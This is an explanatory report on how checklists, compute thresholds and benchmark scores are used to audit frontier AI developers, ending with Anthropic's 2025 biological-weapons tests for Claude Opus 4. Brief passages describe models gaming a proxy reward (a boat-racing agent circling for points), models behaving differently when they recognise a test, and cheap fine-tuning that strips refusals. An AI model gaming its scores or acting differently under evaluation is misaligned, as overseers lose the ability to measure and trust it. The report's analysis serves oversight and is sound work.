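# Checklists and Numerical Thresholds in Audits of Frontier AI Development

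## What a compliance metric measures and how it can mislead

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, the governments that regulate them and the outside bodies that check on them need a way to decide whether the work on a new model is safe enough. They mostly rely on lists of practices that a developer should follow and on numbers that a model or company must either stay below or report crossing. A ticked box or a number becomes a compliance metric when someone uses it to decide whether a developer has met a safety requirement.

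Much of the raw material comes from developers. Many publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks the company tracks, how it tests for them and what it will do about them. With a new model, they usually also publish a system card, which reports the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. The paper adds that auditing in this full sense does not yet exist. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access.

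### What the safety frameworks have in common

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025 and counts how many contain each of nine elements.

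| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
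| Efforts to draw out a model's full ability in tests | 7 |

This table is itself a checklist, and it has a checklist's main weakness, which is that it shows whether a provision exists but not how much it binds. Eight frameworks earn the same tick for having conditions for halting development. One is from G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, which states that it must pause further capabilities development of a model if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. Another is from NVIDIA, whose entry rests on a passing reference to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". METR notes that some of the policies differ substantially and prints the relevant passages so that readers can compare them, but a reader who saw only the count would miss these differences.

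### Four kinds of number

The numbers in laws and frameworks do different jobs, and it is easy to take one for another.

- A scope threshold decides which models or companies a rule covers. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP (single arithmetic steps), while California's SB 53 draws its line at 10^26.
- A capability threshold marks a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or make a decision. The coding-model company Magic names, among other signs, a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software vulnerabilities at least tenfold.
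- An acceptance criterion is a result that a model must achieve before release. xAI requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test.
- A harm threshold says how much death or damage makes an event catastrophic or reportable. SB 53 speaks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

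Magic's tenfold figure is unusual because most capability thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, depends on whether a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Microsoft says its thresholds are qualitative. The developer introduces numbers later, when it picks a test and decides what score would show that a model has reached the level described. That choice often matters more than the wording of the threshold, and readers of the framework may never see it.

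### Why auditors want lists and numbers

Checklists and numerical thresholds let a third person check an audit, because two auditors with the same records should agree on whether a test took place and what the score was. They also let a regulator compare developers and penalise a missed requirement without first having to settle what "safe" means. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds that numbers make forecasts easier to falsify. A forecast that AI will "significantly" raise the damage from cyberattacks is hard to prove wrong, but a forecast of a tenfold rise can be tested against next year's losses.

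Compliance metrics can leave out judgement. Brundage and colleagues give the example of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a company's computer systems at the company's request. Good testers check that the company meets its documented requirements, but they also look for failures that nobody wrote down and combine small weaknesses into a serious one. A checklist written in advance does not cover these discoveries. Looser criteria are not obviously better, though. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards turn into box-ticking, but also that flexible ones encourage developers to look for an auditor who will give them a favourable opinion.

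Lists also leave risks out. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. In METR's comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, only those of Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation. An auditor who checked the other ten companies against their own frameworks could find full compliance without examining how they handle manipulation.

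A compliance audit raises three separate questions: whether the developer carried out a required step, whether the model or company met a numerical threshold, and whether meeting that threshold means the risk is lower. Auditors can settle the first from records and the second by rerunning the test. They cannot settle the third by checking paperwork, because it is a claim about the world outside the test.

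### From a feared harm to an audit conclusion

Suppose the feared harm is an epidemic that somebody starts on purpose. Getting from that harm to a line in an audit report takes a series of substitutions, each of which replaces something with something easier to observe and can go wrong. People first turn the harm into a risk scenario in which a person with some scientific training uses an AI model to make and release a pathogen. They then choose a measurable proxy for the scenario, such as the model's skill at solving laboratory problems. They build a test of that skill, perhaps a few hundred questions, or write a checklist item that requires one. Then they set a pass mark. Finally, an auditor finds that the model passed and concludes that the developer has the risk under control.

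A framework may set a threshold without describing the scenario behind it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Amazon's framework 10% on whether the company uses and publishes risk models. Amazon names a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the reviewers found no step-by-step account of how that help would lead to an attack. Without one, it is hard to say which abilities a test should cover.

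Even with a good scenario, ability is only part of risk. Murray and colleagues calculate risk as the product of three terms: how often someone sets the chain of events in motion, how likely the whole chain is to succeed, and how much harm follows. Testing a model's skill mainly helps estimate the chance of success. It provides little information about how many people would try or whom they would target. It can also miss dangerous combinations of abilities that look tolerable separately. For these reasons, Murray and colleagues criticize current frameworks for setting thresholds for capabilities rather than risk. They contrast this with aviation, where American rules require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

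The contrast is fair, but the aviation rule does not transfer directly to AI. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is very little data on harm directly traceable to AI systems. They fill the gap with structured estimates from experts and explore using language models as additional estimators. The resulting figure has the right units, dollars of damage per year, but it does not show how much it rests on opinion. It still improves on a bare test score because its assumptions are stated, so a critic can dispute them one at a time.

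### Whether the test measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four parts: a phenomenon, a task that represents it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon based on the score. One of the paper's examples is a mathematics test that reuses questions from an exam taken without calculators, for which the examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on these questions and still fail with larger numbers, so a high score would not support a general claim about mathematical ability.

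Bean and 29 expert reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These are mostly academic benchmarks, and the tests that developers use for release decisions may be better or worse. Safety tests are harder to validate, though, because nobody can let a model help with a real attack to check whether its test score was a reliable predictor.

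A valid test can still give too low a score if the testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. A model that refuses a dangerous question may answer it when somebody rewords the request, and a model that fails a task alone may manage it with a web browser, extra training or more computing time. Anthropic's framework, in the version that METR compared, therefore called for tests on models without the safety training that could hide an ability. OpenAI describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may later do. Weak elicitation matters most in a rule-out test, where a low score counts as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a low score is also the result the developer would like. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness,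 and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.

### When every model scores high

The opposite problem is saturation, where models score so high on a test that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. No new model can then pass a rule-out test, which requires a low score. The models aren't necessarily dangerous, since the questions may be easier than the real task. The developer then has to build a harder test or apply stronger safeguards without knowing whether the model needs them.

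*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies a related property, whether a benchmark can still tell the best models apart. It divides the gap between the top score and the fifth-best score by the statistical error expected in that gap to get a ratio, R. Its saturation index, exp(−R²), equals 1 when the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the paper labels high or very high saturation.

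The estimate that about half of the benchmarks are saturated depends on how the error is computed. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues compute the error as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. When they used the actual number, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five bands. So the claim that some benchmarks are much more saturated than others is safer than the claim that about half are saturated. The researchers also found no sign that keeping test questions secret protects a benchmark, but only four of the 60 did so, too few to settle the point. They stress that saturation can be good news if the test was valid and the models have really mastered the task.

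### When developers aim at the number

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its value as a measure once people aim at it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that if a proxy leaves out features that matter to the goal, an AI system that strongly optimizes the proxy will sacrifice those features for even tiny gains in its score. In the standard example, an AI player in a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race.

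Brundage and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to compliance targets, even though companies, unlike game-playing programs, have reasons besides an audit to want a safe model. It could apply without any cheating. Suppose release depends on how often a model refuses a fixed set of dangerous questions. Engineers look at the failures, train the model to refuse similar questions, and stop when the score is good enough. The score improves, but the model's response to the same requests worded differently may hardly change. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies commit not to train on an auditor's questions without consent, and that auditors plant marker text in their tests to detect such training later. These measures would help against leaked questions, but they would do less about safeguards that engineers have fitted, in good faith, to the general style of a well-known test.

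### An invented example of a passing model

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It therefore passes 10 dangerous models and 855 safe ones, so about 1.2% of the 865 models that pass are dangerous.

Now suppose the test catches only 40% of the dangerous models, because the testers put too little effort into elicitation or because developers have learned to aim at the test. It misses 30 dangerous models and still passes the same 855 safe ones. A passing model now has a 30 in 885 chance of being dangerous, or about 3.4%. That is nearly three times the earlier figure, though still below the 5% that applied before anybody ran a test. In general, if p is the share of models that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous models that the test catches and f the share of safe models that it wrongly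 flags, then

chance that a passing model is dangerous = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The audit report would read "passed" in both cases. The chance that a passing model is dangerous also depends on p, which test results don't provide. If models become more capable and 1 in 5 is dangerous, a model that passes the better test has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous, and one that passes the worse test has a 14.3% chance. For a real test of, say, help with biological weapons, an auditor would have to estimate c from very little evidence, since measuring it directly would take a collection of models already shown to be dangerous by other means.

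## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

The European Union and three American states decide which frontier developers and models their rules cover mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A badly placed threshold can let a dangerous model escape scrutiny, however good the tests are for the models that are covered.

### Counting the operations

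A language model stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters, and it reads text in short pieces called tokens. In training, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Training compute C is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is one. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

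C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta published the same figure. It is almost four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a little over a third of the threshold in the American state laws.

Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the size of the model. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another has 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

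A developer can also estimate training compute from hardware use, with C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the seconds they ran, H their peak speed and U the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission gives the example of a model that needed 370,000 chip-hours at a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. It assumes that U was 50% and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If U were 30%, the estimate would be 3.9 × 10^23. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A company could therefore report 9 × 10^24 in good faith, just under the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25.

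### Where the lines stand

The American threshold of 10^26 originated in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers of models above that level were subject to the order's reporting requirements, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws kept the threshold. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York rewrote its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's approach, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026). Both the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

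| Law | Compute line | Company test | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP (presumption of systemic risk) | None | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California | The legislature, with yearly reports from 2028 |
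| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | The legislature, with yearly reports from 2029 |

The EU also uses a lower threshold to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission's indicative criterion is training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the Commission's working paper had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because the models below 10^23 in its reference list came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it did not consider them typical of what the Act should cover.

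The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must estimate the compute before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. It may then argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. It can offer measured or forecast benchmark scores as evidence, but not its safeguards. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties.

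The state laws have no such procedure. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition almost word for word, though New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities. Anyone who trains such a model must make some basic disclosures and report incidents. Heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

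### Why lawmakers chose compute

The main practical advantage of using compute is that a company knows roughly how much a model will take before the model exists, because it has to reserve chips months ahead. Capabilities can be tested only once there is a model. The European Commission adds that compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It also calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it will keep looking for other criteria.

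California's lawmakers wrote similar preferences into SB 53. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how complicated it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria. Brundage and colleagues likewise argue, more generally, that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and explain than direct measures of ability, and that they let companies predict whether they will be covered.

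Another argument for compute thresholds is technical: when developers keep their methods the same and add data and parameters together, language models get better at predicting text in a fairly regular way. This argument is weaker in practice because developers change their methods.

### What the count leaves out

Brundage and colleagues use pre-training compute, the operations used in the first and usually largest stage of training, as their example of a proxy that can go wrong. Two other uses of compute have since become more important: reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, and test-time compute, the operations a model performs while it answers.

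The legal texts largely cover compute used for reinforcement learning. The state laws include it by name, and the European Commission counts any compute that directly changes a model's parameters. But an outsider who estimates training compute as 6 × P × D, from a model's published parameter count (P) and amount of training text (D), will still leave out the reinforcement learning.

None of the four laws counts test-time compute. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to generate 1,000 tokens and about 2 × 10^17 to generate a million tokens of reasoning. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one does not, but the model's training compute is the same for both.

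Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "parent", opens a larger gap. The student picks up some of the parent's ability with relatively little compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer counts the operations that the parent spends writing private training text for the student, but not the operations that went into training the parent. Suppose a company uses 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train a parent with a trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The parent then writes a trillion tokens of new text, which takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, including the new text, takes another 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below both the European and American thresholds, although much of its ability came from a model above both.

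The New York State Senate's original text of the RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment replaced that text with California's definition, which covers "other material modifications" to an earlier model but does not mention distillation. A court may have to decide whether a distilled model counts as a modification of the model it was distilled from.

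In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama and stay below it, although a new model trained with that much compute would exceed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. If the company could neither learn nor estimate how much compute the original used, the threshold for modifications would fall to a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as forward-looking. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less compute than either threshold for modifications.

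An operation count also does not reflect what the training data contained. Brundage and colleagues warn that a model trained on particular kinds of data might be dangerous in one field and still do badly on general tests. Biden's executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The state laws do not cover such specialised models at any level of compute, because they apply only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use.

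### Abilities get cheaper while the line stays put

Better methods also reduce the compute that a given ability requires. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI training, has put the fall for language models at roughly threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today takes

10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, and

10^26 ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three.

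If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that first appears in a model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations will appear two years later in models just above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and a year after that in models below both. More generally, if the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C operations today will fall below a threshold L after log(C/L) ÷ log(r) years. Going from 10^26 to 10^25 takes 2.1 years when r is 3 and 3.3 years when r is 2, so even if the threefold estimate is well off, a fixed threshold would still become outdated quickly compared with most legislation.

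At the same time, developers are spending more, which pushes more models over the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 now, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore be too strict, because it covers a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier, and also too lenient, because it misses efficient models with abilities once found only above it.

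The EU's procedure for contesting the presumption may help with the first problem, but it also gives developers an argument for taking a model out of the systemic-risk class once better models come out. "High-impact capabilities" means the abilities of the most advanced models, so the Commission expects the standard to rise over time, even though a model that could help somebody plan an attack is no safer once a better one exists.

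### How well compute tracks ability, and who can check

Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had gained more from reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it would have from another very large pre-training run.

This is an estimate about only two models, and OpenAI has not published the compute for either. Epoch expected OpenAI's next generation to use more compute again. A thousandfold difference in compute will still separate strong models from weak ones of the same year, but a twofold or threefold difference may not, and competing developers' best models can easily differ by that much. A threshold that falls among those models will misclassify some of them.

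Outsiders often cannot tell which side of a threshold a model is on. In the EU, a developer that crosses 10^25 must give the Commission its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain its method, but the Commission protects trade secrets and the public may see none of it. Meta, unlike most large American developers, published its figure for Llama. Sources therefore disagree about whom the laws cover. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* states that no current model exceeds 10^26 and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Crowell & Moring count a handful of models already over it. Brookings must be wrong about the distance at least, because Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, falls short of 10^26 by a factor of only 2.6.

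No clear public case has emerged of a developer shaping a model to stay under a compute threshold. This is only weak evidence that none has done so, because such a case would be hard to recognise. Distillation and efficient training save money, so developers have good reason to use them regardless of regulation. An auditor could not infer a developer's motives just from seeing that it trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, slightly below the EU threshold of 10^25.

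### Other ways to choose who is covered

Some lawmakers have also set thresholds by cost. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in compute, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The cost condition would have narrowed the bill's scope as compute became cheaper. Once the price fell below a dollar per 10^18 operations, a model trained with just over 10^26 would no longer have been covered, even though its capabilities were the same. A separate Illinois General Assembly bill joined the same two figures with "or", so either one would be enough, and the bill would also cover an expensive model trained with fewer operations.

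New York first defined a large developer by how much it had spent. The total had to exceed $100 million, and at least one frontier model had to have cost over $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the switch to $500 million in revenue. Revenue is easy to verify because accountants already measure it, but it mainly shows whether a company can afford to comply. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and have only the basic duties. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, California lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents, and for the same reason removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation.

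Measuring a system's abilities directly would track risk more closely than measuring its training compute. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. They see problems with this definition, including that very few systems might qualify if scores stopped rising. A legal test of this kind would also share the weaknesses of benchmarks, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation would have no reason to try to elicit its system's full abilities.

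A law could instead regulate the company as a whole, for example by covering every model from a firm that spends more than a set amount on AI research. This would cover student models trained by distillation and models that a company uses only internally. But it would also require safety work on a large firm's harmless products, and would still miss a small firm that modified a powerful open model.

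Compute is easiest to defend as a first filter. Supporters of SB 53 quoted in the California Legislature's analysis argued that its threshold covers only companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Such companies can afford some unnecessary paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake, so the defence also depends on whether regulators can deal with models the filter misses. Brundage and colleagues suggest using several thresholds, any one of which would be enough, and letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions. The EU has part of this. The Commission could designate the student model in the earlier example, despite its 8 × 10^24 FLOP, if it turned out to be as capable as the leading models. No official in California has that power. In SB 53's findings, the Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier,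 may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

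## Biological-weapons tests and Anthropic's 2025 safeguards decision

A compute threshold identifies models that deserve scrutiny, but developers have to test a model to find out what it can do. The tests with the highest stakes concern biological weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than it had used before. It published most of the pass marks and scores at the same time, so the case is unusually well documented, and outsiders can see how far the numbers determined the decision to tighten safeguards.

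### From a sentence to a set of tests

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every Anthropic model before Claude Opus 4 had been at ASL-2. The *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 describes the capability threshold for ASL-3 in words. A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. Anthropic compares this help with what people could achieve using the tools available in 2023.

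Anthropic's threshold relied on the word "significantly" rather than a number, so the company needed tests that could stand in for it. Most were rule-out tests, in which a low score is evidence that a model has not crossed the threshold. A few were rule-in tests, in which a high score is evidence that it has. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually need human participants. Anthropic concentrated on biology, where it thought the worst outcomes were most severe, and relied on government partners for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

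### The planning trial

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary resources. For its trial, Anthropic hired participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor and placed them in groups of 8 to 10. They had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

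Anthropic measured uplift as the AI group's average score divided by the control group's. Its threat analysis indicated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The control group scored 25% ± 13%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. The ratio was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant, with or without Claude, made critical errors.

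The result of 2.53 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it close enough that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

The statistics support that caution. Suppose that ±13% describes the spread of scores among nine people in each group, which is the most favourable reading. The standard error of each average is then about 13 ÷ √9 = 4.3 percentage points, and the relative error of the ratio is about

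√[(4.3/25)² + (4.3/63)²] ≈ 0.19.

That gives a 95% interval for the uplift of roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which easily includes 2.8. If ±13% already describes the uncertainty in the averages, the interval is wider. The ratio is also sensitive to the control group's average. If those participants had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have given a ratio of about 2.9, above the 2.8 threshold.

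The upper threshold, five times the control group's score, may have been impossible to reach. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. If the rubric stopped at 100%, no model could have produced a ratio above 4, however dangerous it was. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would also have been impossible to reach if it meant the difference between the two groups' scores, which could be at most 0.75. Anthropic did not publish the rubric or the range of scores, so scores above 100% may have been possible.

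### The other tests

Anthropic ran several more tests for ASL-3, most of them on the model without human participants.

| Test | Design | Mark | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | Deloitte's biosecurity specialists tried for three days to get dangerous help | None; a written judgement | Substantially higher risk in some areas, but critical errors remained |
| Long-form virology tasks | Two multi-step tasks, done with software tools | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
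| Virology Capabilities Test | Questions with text and images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the mark |
| Weapons knowledge | 33 questions, graded by outside experts | Match or beat experts on 27 | 17 |
| Screening evasion | Ten design problems that gene-synthesis companies' safety checks should catch | Complete success on at least one | None |
| LAB-Bench subset | Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Reached on three |

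The marks did not automatically rule a model in or out. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in mark on one of the virology tasks, but Anthropic did not conclude that it had crossed the threshold. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the same tasks, in the middle zone that called for further evaluation, and Anthropic judged it below the threshold after looking at the other evidence.

The Virology Capabilities Test shows how a mark can lose its use. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed it to measure how well a model troubleshoots laboratory work, including practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. In the version Anthropic used, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The 22.1% baseline comes from expert virologists who could search the internet and answered questions in their own specialities. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model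 before Opus 4, had already beaten it, and Anthropic had released that model under ASL-2. By the time Anthropic tested Opus 4, it considered the test saturated. (xAI included a virology pass mark in a draft of its own framework.)

Scores also depend on how testers count repeated attempts. For the long-form virology tasks, Anthropic credited the model with its best results over five attempts. For a set of harder questions meant for ASL-4, the level concerned with help to state weapons programmes, it used the average because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on those questions and would have scored 0.81 if Anthropic had counted the best of 30 attempts at each. An attacker would have the same difficulty with at least some of the long-form tasks, so counting the best attempts there was the more cautious choice.

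### A model that Anthropic could not clear

Anthropic had no formula for combining these results. One internal team collected the highest scores from any version of the model and wrote a report, and another team criticised it. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision. They had not found that Opus 4 crossed the ASL-3 threshold but could not rule it out, so they applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. They ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4 and released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

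Anthropic explained that its policy requires the stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. An uplift of 2.53 was not low enough to show that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold, so the stronger safeguards applied. Under a rule that required proof of danger, the same result would have left the model at ASL-2.

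Under the rule, weak evidence counts against the developer, which reduces the usual incentive to test lightly. It doesn't remove that incentive, because weak elicitation can still lower a score and Anthropic decides for itself what "sufficiently far" means. Anthropic had also made caution easier by preparing early. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that it began implementing the safeguards in anticipation of models that might need them. A company without such safeguards ready would have had to delay its release, and might have been tempted to interpret the same scores more generously.

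The main addition for users was a set of classifiers, programs that monitor conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around them, and used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. It reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if later tests showed the model didn't need them. It also acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate requests. This does little harm compared with an epidemic, but it affects biologists with harmless questions, so a precautionary rule still needs tests that can show when a model is safe.

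### Whether the tests track the risk

In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined the biological-risk tests of eight developers. About 40% of Anthropic's tests were automatically graded question-and-answer benchmarks, compared with about half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These benchmarks are the easiest tests to compare across companies, but models had quickly matched or passed human experts on most of them.

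They argue mainly that evaluators can learn more from a low score than from a high one. A model that cannot answer questions about laboratory work probably cannot guide a novice through it. A model that answers them well might be able to, but the novice could still fail for many reasons the questions don't cover. Rule-out tests therefore worked reasonably well only while models were weak.

Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than LAB-Bench, a general biology benchmark. In one part of LAB-Bench, models must find errors that the benchmark's designers planted in published laboratory instructions. A real attacker could look up the correct instructions, so it is unclear how a high score on this part relates to risk.

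Other tests may be closer to the real task, but outsiders know too little about them to judge. Developers have good reason to keep some details secret, since a precise account of what a model can do might help an attacker. Ho and Berg doubt that this explains every omission. The range of possible scores in the planning trial, for example, would be of little use to an attacker.

Sceptics objected that some laboratory skill comes only from practice, and that an attacker needs equipment and materials as well as information. Both objections remained largely untested. Ho and Berg accept that written tests barely address either, but they suspect sceptics overstate the first, because virologists do not generally treat hands-on skill as more important than other obstacles. As for the second, many people already have access to laboratories.

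They concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could help amateurs build biological weapons, and that Anthropic was still "largely justified" in applying ASL-3. These conclusions are consistent because Anthropic needed evidence that the risk was low, and poor tests could not provide it.

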